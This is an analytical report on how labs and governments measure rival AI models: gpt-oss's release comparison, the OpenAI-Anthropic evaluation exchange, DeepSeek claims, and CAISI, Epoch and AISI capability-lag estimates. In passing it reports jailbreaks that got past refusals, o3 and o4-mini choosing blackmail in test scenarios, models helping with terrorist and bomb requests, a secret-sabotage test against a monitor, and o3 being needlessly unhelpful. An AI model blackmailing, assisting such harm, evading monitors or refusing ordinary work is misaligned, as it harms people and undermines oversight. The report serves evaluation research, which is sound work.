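OpenAI did less to draw out the Chinese models' full capabilities than it did for gpt-oss. It used jailbreaks when they refused to answer the Gryphon questions, but it didn't retrain them or give them the same tools. As a rough substitute, it tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service that apparently combines DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst these models could do, explaining that they couldn't retrain every model in the comparison. They attribute most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to browsing and removing refusals. Giving every rival a browser might therefore have closed much of the gap with fairly little effort.

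This bias favored caution in the decision to release gpt-oss. In an invented example, retrained gpt-oss scores 65% on a test, and the best rival scores 60% with little effort to improve its score but would score 68% with the same training. OpenAI would think gpt-oss added 5 points to what attackers could already get, when it added nothing. If OpenAI was willing to release the model despite that apparent increase, a fairer comparison would have strengthened its case.

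But the bias is dangerous for anyone, such as a competitor or government, who uses the study to judge the rivals. If the capability threshold were 66%, a rival model that scored 60% would look safe, even though an attacker could raise its score to 68%.

OpenAI may also have underestimated gpt-oss, which would make the release look safer than it was. The training set it used for the tests was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The team did not try putting back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. The software around the model was basic, and outside reviewers made urgent recommendations that OpenAI did not adopt, including using a stronger set-up in all the tests.

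### How the comparison supported the release

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the retraining and concluded that the model did not reach High. Based on its comparison with other open-weight models, OpenAI decided that a significant advance was unlikely.

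OpenAI did not need its competitor clause, which applies only to models that reach High. The comparison was additional evidence that the release would do little harm.

The verdict on gpt-oss still depended partly on OpenAI's earlier decision to place o3 below High, since a model that scored lower than o3 looked safe by comparison. But ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had treated as High, scored similarly to o3, and this cast some doubt on the earlier decision. If OpenAI had underestimated o3, it could easily have underestimated gpt-oss as well.

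OpenAI's comparison also used whichever rival did best on each test. Suppose one Chinese model can explain how to grow a pathogen but not how to fix a failed experiment, and another has the opposite strengths. A new model could match the better of the two on every test and still be the first to combine both skills. This matters less if attackers can use both older models, as experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest they sometimes could.

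SecureBio found that retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528, then the most capable open-weight model available. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with retrained gpt-oss. The timing helped OpenAI's case, but the results most favourable to release came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues warn that risk could build up gradually, as in the "boiling frog" effect, and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

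OpenAI let outsiders examine its method. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang received an early draft and unpublished details about the training data, and could question the team for an hour. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent, and one result was the new test of unpublished procedures.

An outsider could repeat part of the comparison, because the original version of ProtocolQA and the weights of gpt-oss and its rivals are public. Repeating all of it would require OpenAI's private questions and the retrained model, which the company has not released.

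### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Closed models are harder to test without their developers' help. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

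Each company tested the other's models through a public API, without access to the weights. The models' owner relaxed some filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests, but the models were still trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's written reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out tests that relied on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a more powerful OpenAI model, because its testing software didn't support that model.

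Anthropic had one Claude model invent scenarios and play the user in more than a thousand long conversations, and had another grade the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or making a bomb, sometimes when the user gave only a flimsy excuse. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were even more cautious. Caution also made o3 inappropriately unhelpful in about 4% of these conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

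In a separate set of invented situations that tempted models to commit blackmail, o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to change the situations for these two models, so Bowman and colleagues advise against comparing the figures with those for other models.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models resisted jailbreaks, followed instructions in the right order of priority and made up facts. Both Claude models and o3 protected a secret password in every test. The Claude models were somewhat easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's reasoning models, particularly when the tester put a harmful request in the past tense. Without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, whereas OpenAI's models usually attempted an answer and made more mistakes.

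OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, to test models in 13 scenarios where they might lie or secretly break a rule. It ran each scenario 100 times and found almost no difference overall between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Each company's test setup put the other's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's automatic grader often misclassified tactful refusals as compliance, and did so more with the Claude models. When OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of Claude's apparent deficit on one set of jailbreaks came from grading errors. These problems could have arisen without bad faith, because a lab knows its own models best and designs its tests around them.

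### Behaviour and capability

The exchange mainly tested propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity, rather than the abilities that define a capability threshold. In one of Anthropic's tests, GPT-4.1 gave five detailed steps for preparing a biological weapon, and a Claude model rated the answer as highly concerning. This shows that GPT-4.1 would try to help, but not that the steps would work or that a novice would get further with them. Similarly, a refusal from o3 would not have shown that it was any less able to produce such steps.

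One test in the exchange measured an ability. Anthropic asked models to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, with another model watching for sabotage. Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps and so made them look less capable than they were.

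The results are more useful for judging the safeguards built into the models. An attacker using ChatGPT would also have to get past filters that were relaxed or absent in the tests. OpenAI's competitor clause requires it to show that a rival's protection as a whole is weaker than its own, and its findings could not have shown that about Anthropic. OpenAI wrote that it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons and that sweeping claims would be inappropriate. It had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, so some of the results were already out of date.

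### Amodei's claim about DeepSeek

Anthropic had no such agreement with DeepSeek but didn't need one, because DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. In an interview on the podcast *ChinaTalk* on 5 February (Schneider, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had tested whether DeepSeek's models would provide information about biological weapons that was hard to find on Google or in textbooks.

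Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing information about bioweapons. He added that he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next.

His claim was therefore mostly about safeguards. A listener who heard only that DeepSeek had done worst on a bioweapons test could easily have concluded that its model was the best at helping to make a bioweapon. Amodei didn't give scores, say how many questions Anthropic had asked, or name the other models. Outsiders could download R1 and try their own questions, but they couldn't check his ranking.

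Anthropic published some figures seven months later. Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, had testified to a US House committee and then answered further questions in writing. His answers, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), describe Anthropic's tests of R1-0528, the May update that OpenAI also used in its comparison. R1-0528 refused four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12.

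The gap is probably real. R1-0528 refused 33 percentage points fewer questions than the Claude model that refused 12, with a rough 95% interval of 8 to 58 points. But the figures are less stark than the claim in February. R1-0528 refused some questions, though it was a newer model than the one Amodei had described. The Claude models refused only about half, although the member of Congress who asked Clark about the tests had said that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests.

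Clark also reported that neither version of R1 had capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". R1-0528 was about six months behind the leading American models in most areas that Anthropic tested, and was little better at biology than the original R1. By this account, DeepSeek would have met a competitor clause's condition on weak safeguards but not its condition on dangerous capabilities. A lab that remembered only the lack of "blocks" might have invoked such a clause by mistake.

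Clark did not publish the questions, explain how Anthropic prompted the models, or say whether Claude's classifiers were on. If they were, some of Claude's refusals may have come from filters that a downloaded copy of R1 would not have. The comparison would still be fair for someone choosing between Claude's service and a free download, but it would be a poor way to judge how each company trains its models.

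### Skill and self-interest

AI developers have some advantages as testers. OpenAI could retrain gpt-oss with the methods it uses for its best models, and it had spent years building biology tests with specialists. Few outside groups could have done the same. OpenAI's private questions also helped, though outsiders have to trust what it reports about them.

The tester's commercial interest can favor different results. A company benefits from its rivals looking capable if it wants to release a model or relax its safeguards, and from a rival looking dangerous or careless if it wants tougher rules for that rival.

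OpenAI stood to gain from high scores for the Chinese models, which would support releasing gpt-oss, but its method probably understated those scores. The comparison is therefore a more credible case for release than the conflict of interest alone would suggest. It is weaker where OpenAI's choices helped its case, such as comparing gpt-oss with the best rival on each test.

Anthropic had a more obvious stake in the DeepSeek result. In the same interview, Amodei called DeepSeek a new competitor and argued for tighter controls on advanced chip exports to China. In his written answers, Clark also asked Congress to keep DeepSeek from getting the computing infrastructure it would need to overtake American companies. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* quotes a Chinese commentator who agreed that safety mattered but warned against using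 it as "a shield to enforce technological hegemony".

The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the tests were wrong. Amodei and Clark volunteered that DeepSeek's models were not yet dangerous, which weakened their argument for urgent action. That statement deserves more trust than the ranking, which helped their case and couldn't be checked by anyone outside Anthropic.

A company can also mislead readers by testing several rivals and publishing only the most convenient result, even if that result is accurate. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, but no rule required them to publish everything they found. Their exchange offered some protection, since each company knew the other was about to publish too, and they shared their results beforehand to catch misunderstandings.

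Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because they take so much organising, and they think publishing test materials for others to use would reach more models. For national security risks, Clark wanted the government to do more of the testing, as it has since done with DeepSeek. He told Congress that Anthropic had less expertise in this area than the government, and that the country needed tests that people would broadly accept as legitimate.

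## The US government's measurements of DeepSeek's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now responsible for the government testing that Clark asked for. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) sets out CAISI's mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the use of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence in an adversary's AI.

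CAISI has no model to release, so it lacks an AI lab's most obvious motive for misjudging a competitor's model. But it works for a government that wants American companies to stay ahead.

### The first reports

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other government agencies. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's servers.

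The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Anthropic had found a smaller difference when it asked R1-0528 about biological weapons, perhaps because its questions and prompts were different. Both sets of results suggest that DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards and were less capable than American ones.

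CAISI's next report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
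| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

Chinese models had become better at hacking on one benchmark but not on another. Kimi K2 Thinking beat DeepSeek's V3.1 by almost 14 points on CVE-Bench but only matched it on Cybench, where it also scored below OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. In mathematics, it slightly outscored GPT-5. "A modest improvement" is a fair summary of the whole table, but a poor guide for someone worried about a particular skill.

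### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation a week later. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. It found that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
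| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
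| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. For the other, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a "semi-private" collection that only a limited number of outsiders may have seen.

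CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of them and estimated its 32% score from the results. This score is therefore a less direct measurement than the others, though it matters more for a cyber threshold.

### The gap between DeepSeek's claims and CAISI's results

CAISI interpreted the results in DeepSeek's technical report as showing that V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. In CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

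DeepSeek claimed less in its written conclusion than in its charts. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations quotes the conclusion in Homeland Security Newswire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The company wrote that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", and compared its reasoning and agentic abilities with those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and CAISI's of eight therefore differ by much less than CAISI's comparison suggests.

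Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI names three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report did not include and on which V4 Pro did worse: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. V4 Pro averages 41% on these three, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6. The two models score about the same on the other six, where V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 averages 87%.

This pattern has at least two possible explanations. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 Pro to do well on familiar public benchmarks, or some of the answers may have leaked into its training data. Alternatively, the model may be weaker at hacking, long programming jobs and unfamiliar puzzles. The hacking result fits the second explanation better, because CTF-Archive-Diamond is a public benchmark and V4 Pro still did badly on it. The mathematics tests are little help in comparing the two models, since both score above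 90%.

A faulty installation could also have lowered V4 Pro's scores. CAISI checked for this by repeating DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond test and got the same result, which is good evidence that the model was running properly. But GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so the matching result doesn't show that CAISI's agent software, which lets a model run commands and see the results, suited V4 Pro as well as it suited the American models.

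### Models and tasks on one scale

CAISI combines these scores into a single figure using an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing for estimating both each student's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI treats the models as students and the individual benchmark tasks as questions.

Each model gets a capability, θ, and each task gets a difficulty, δ, on the same scale. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, the formula is:

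p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ) / 400))

CAISI starts with a grid of which models solved which tasks. A computer then finds the capability of each model and the difficulty of each task that best fit the grid. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty. The method works even with gaps in the grid, so CAISI could estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from part of the test.

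The scale is easiest to understand in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) states that 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. Therefore, 200 extra points multiply them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three in the V4 Pro report.

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. The table applies the formula to an easier and a harder task.

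| Model | Capability | Chance on a task of difficulty 800 | Chance on a task of difficulty 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 43% | 7% |
| V4 Pro | 800 | 50% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 76% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 93% | 59% |

The method assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything, so it predicts that Opus 4.6 is more likely than V4 Pro to solve any task. Yet V4 Pro scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. Some of these leads could be chance (OTIS-AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so five percentage points is one or two problems), but V4 Pro's results in mathematics and hacking are so different that a single number can't fully describe both.

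The number also depends on CAISI's decision to give its five domains equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine benchmarks, so unless CAISI included an older test in that domain, it counted as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together. V4 Pro did badly on ARC-AGI-2 and well in mathematics, so weighting all nine benchmarks equally would have made the model look better.

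### Turning a score into months

A Chinese model's lag is the time between its release and the earlier date when an American model, or the American trend line, reached the same capability. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, so if both score 800, the lag is eight and a half months.

By the same figures, American models improved by roughly 54 points a month, from about 800 with GPT-5 to 1,260 with GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months later, the day before V4 Pro. At that rate, a Chinese model that scored 908 on the day of V4 Pro's release would have lagged by six and a half months, two months less than V4 Pro did. CAISI's 95% interval for V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress.

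The larger uncertainty is in the trend line, which CAISI fits to a series of leading models. A line drawn through only Opus 4.6 (999 points in early February) and GPT-5.5 (1,260 points in late April) would rise by more than 100 points a month and pass 800 in December 2025, giving V4 Pro a lag of about four and a half months. Two models are too few for a trend, but the calculation shows how much the estimated lag can change while V4 Pro's score stays the same.

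The lag also reflects only past progress, so a lab can't tell from it how long Chinese developers will need to match GPT-5.5. If they gained a hypothetical 40 points a month, they would need eleven and a half months to make up the 460 points.

### Epoch AI's estimate of four months

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

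Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its statistical model, which resembles CAISI's. One difference is that Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark as a whole (Epoch AI, *Methodology*), while CAISI estimates one for each task.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results and recalculated the index. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch counted it as having caught up.

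This rule is generous, because an open-weight model can count as having caught up with a model that is probably better. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose from four months to six, which removes half of the apparent disagreement with CAISI.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter rule works. It came out on 20 April 2026 with an index score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release the previous November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind on its first day. By 28 May it was more than six months behind because time had passed. Epoch averages the lag over all these days, while comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5 gives the lag on the day of release. Averaging tends to make the lag longer, so it can't explain why Epoch's figure is lower.

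The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the rest. Edwards and Emberson warn that their figure may understate the true gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. They also warn that the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. V4 Pro had no score in the index at the time, so Epoch was estimating the average position of open-weight models, including American ones, while CAISI was judging one Chinese model.

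Epoch and CAISI hardly disagree about raw capability. Epoch found an average gap of 8 index points and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI put V4 Pro at the level of GPT-5 one day after GPT-5.5 came out, which is the same gap. They differ mainly in how they convert that gap into months.

Other measurements of the lag give different figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports about seven months on a test of whether models can understand photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis to match Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to an OpenAI model only 3.4 months older.

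By October 2026 the gap had apparently narrowed on at least one measure. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an estimate by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese model was 3% behind the best American one on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. He put the gap at about 9% in May. This difference in scores doesn't convert directly into months. Still, CAISI's figure describes V4 Pro in spring 2026, so a lab shouldn't apply it to DeepSeek's newer models without testing them.

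### What an overall lag leaves open about a threshold

The lag is weak evidence that V4 Pro would reach OpenAI's High capability threshold in biology. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High, and CAISI found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5. But OpenAI's decision was precautionary, and CAISI's comparison averaged results over five domains and did not include a test of help with biological weapons.

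V4 Pro could be either more or less dangerous in biology than the average suggests. On FrontierScience, which includes biology, it beat Opus 4.6 and came within five points of GPT-5.5, so its lag in science may be shorter than eight months. But FrontierScience consists of olympiad and research-level questions, and doesn't test whether a novice could use V4 Pro to produce a virus. The 2025 laboratory trial could not settle that question even for the American models it used.

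The evidence on hacking is closer to the threshold but incomplete. V4 Pro scored 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, less than half of GPT-5.5's score. These challenges are self-contained, so the result doesn't show whether the model could get through a defended network from start to finish. A model's lag behind the frontier in hacking can also differ from its overall lag. CAISI later estimated both for GLM-5.2 and found it about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

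Repeated attempts can also make up for some of the lag. On a task of difficulty 1,200, ten independent attempts would raise V4 Pro's chance of solving it from 9% to 61%, slightly above GPT-5.5's chance in a single attempt. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will lack it every time. But an attacker with the weights can try as often as he can afford, and V4 Pro is fairly cheap to use. CAISI compared its cost with that of an American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on seven benchmarks, and V4 Pro cost less on five of them.

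CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss for dangerous work, but CAISI did not report doing this with V4 Pro. Anyone judging V4 Pro against a threshold can therefore treat CAISI's scores only as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The difference between four months and eight matters for planning too. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, so Epoch's figure would put an open-weight equivalent in June and the longer estimate would put it in October. Network defenders who prepared for October would be four months late if the equivalent arrived in June. If it arrived in October, a lab that relied on the shorter estimate to decide when to relax its own safeguards could relax them four months before attackers had an equivalent to use.

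### Criticisms and replies

Critics most often question CAISI's motives. When the first report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said, in discussing the V4 Pro report, that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

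In its first report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, pointed out that CAISI had left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation. Including Grok might have made the American models look worse on that measure, but it would not have changed DeepSeek's scores on hacking or programming.

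CAISI has a good answer to the charge that it picked tests to embarrass DeepSeek. It says it committed to the V4 Pro benchmarks before seeing the results. It also published findings that helped DeepSeek, such as the model's low cost and strong mathematics scores. Anyone can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, but not PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

If political pressure influenced CAISI's results, the direction of the bias would be hard to predict. An official who wants to show that export controls are working benefits if DeepSeek's models look weak, while one who wants to restrict Chinese models benefits if they look dangerous. Only a bias towards making the models look weak would cause CAISI to miss that one had crossed a threshold.

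The Decoder also disputed the impression that China was falling further behind. CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. The two organisations use different tests, but CAISI's scale may also contribute to the difference. On a single set of equally hard tasks, a lead of 60% to 50% is worth about 70 points on that scale. A lead of 96% to 90% is worth about 170 points, because the scale depends on the odds of success, which are 24 to 1 at 96% and 9 to 1 at 90%. The gap in CAISI's points could therefore grow even if the percentage gap between two countries' models stayed the same or shrank.

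*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection to any such scale, arguing that these methods measure a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which is a distorted picture of capability. Developers build models with benchmarks in mind, and researchers write new benchmarks in response to the models, so two indexes can agree because they share the same distortion. This undermines the exact number of months more than the ranking, because GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro on eight of the nine benchmarks and tied on the other, which would put it ahead under any sensible weighting.

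CAISI was slow to explain its methods. In the V4 Pro report, it promised fuller accounts of PortBench and of its statistical model. The GLM-5.2 report in July added some detail, including that CAISI fits its trend lines to leading models from OpenAI's o1 onwards. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, so a tester who did not know about the prompt would have underestimated the model. CAISI's check on V4 Pro's GPQA-Diamond score could not rule out that V4 Pro was similarly underestimated on the hacking and programming tests.

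## British and American cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI gave V4 Pro a single overall lag, although the model was strong in mathematics and weak in hacking. For GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, CAISI calculated both an overall lag and a separate one for hacking, which is more useful for comparing the model with a cyber threshold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of open-weight models and hacking the same month, July 2026. The two agencies then jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model, shortly before Moonshot released the weights.

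### One model, two lags

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, then only about four months old. CAISI estimated both by fitting its item response model once to all its benchmarks and once to the cyber tests alone.

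The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (programming) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

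GLM-5.2 had almost no lag in mathematics, where all the models score close to the maximum, but it was far behind in programming. Opus 4.6 roughly matched GLM-5.2 at hacking but was far better at rewriting software in another language, having scored 60% on PortBench in CAISI's earlier tests.

A lab that applied the six-month lag to hacking would therefore have underestimated GLM-5.2. The two-month difference is only approximate, though. Opus 4.6 had also scored 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so GLM-5.2 may have been slightly behind it even in hacking.

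For a competitor, Z.ai's announcement would have been a poor substitute for these tests. The company placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench test. Z.ai published no cyber scores.

### What GLM-5.2 refused to do

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by sending it 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks. Even with the most effective one, the model still refused most requests, and its answers tended to become less detailed.

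GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without stating a malicious purpose. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The model never refused, although each task could run to 300 turns. Security researchers build exploits for legitimate reasons, so a model that refused all such work would be useless to them, but attackers can also leave out their reasons when they ask for help.

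GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result concerns only the model's safeguards.

CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, so it calls its findings a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### AISI's study of the cyber lag

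The British study, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight were for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

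AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a corporate network. The attacker must complete 32 steps in order, moving through about 20 machines in four separate parts of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten attempts and scored it by the average number of steps it completed.

The two kinds of test gave different lags. The table compares them with CAISI's results for the same models.

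| Open-weight model | Test | Closest earlier model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber score | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
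| V4 Pro | CAISI's overall score | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That fits GLM-5.2 well. But V4 Pro must have lagged by more than seven months on The Last Ones, because it did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking.

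GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the range until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked a particular hacking skill or had trouble keeping a long plan going. If it only lacked a skill, a human who took over for one difficult step might get it moving again, but a model that had trouble with long plans would need repeated help. AISI considers the range weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

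The lag also doesn't account for cost. On tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, though this comparison covers only tasks that V4 Pro could already do reliably.

AISI warned against applying its figures to anything except hacking, because it had tested nothing else. A lab could not, for example, infer from them that open-weight models were four months behind in biology.

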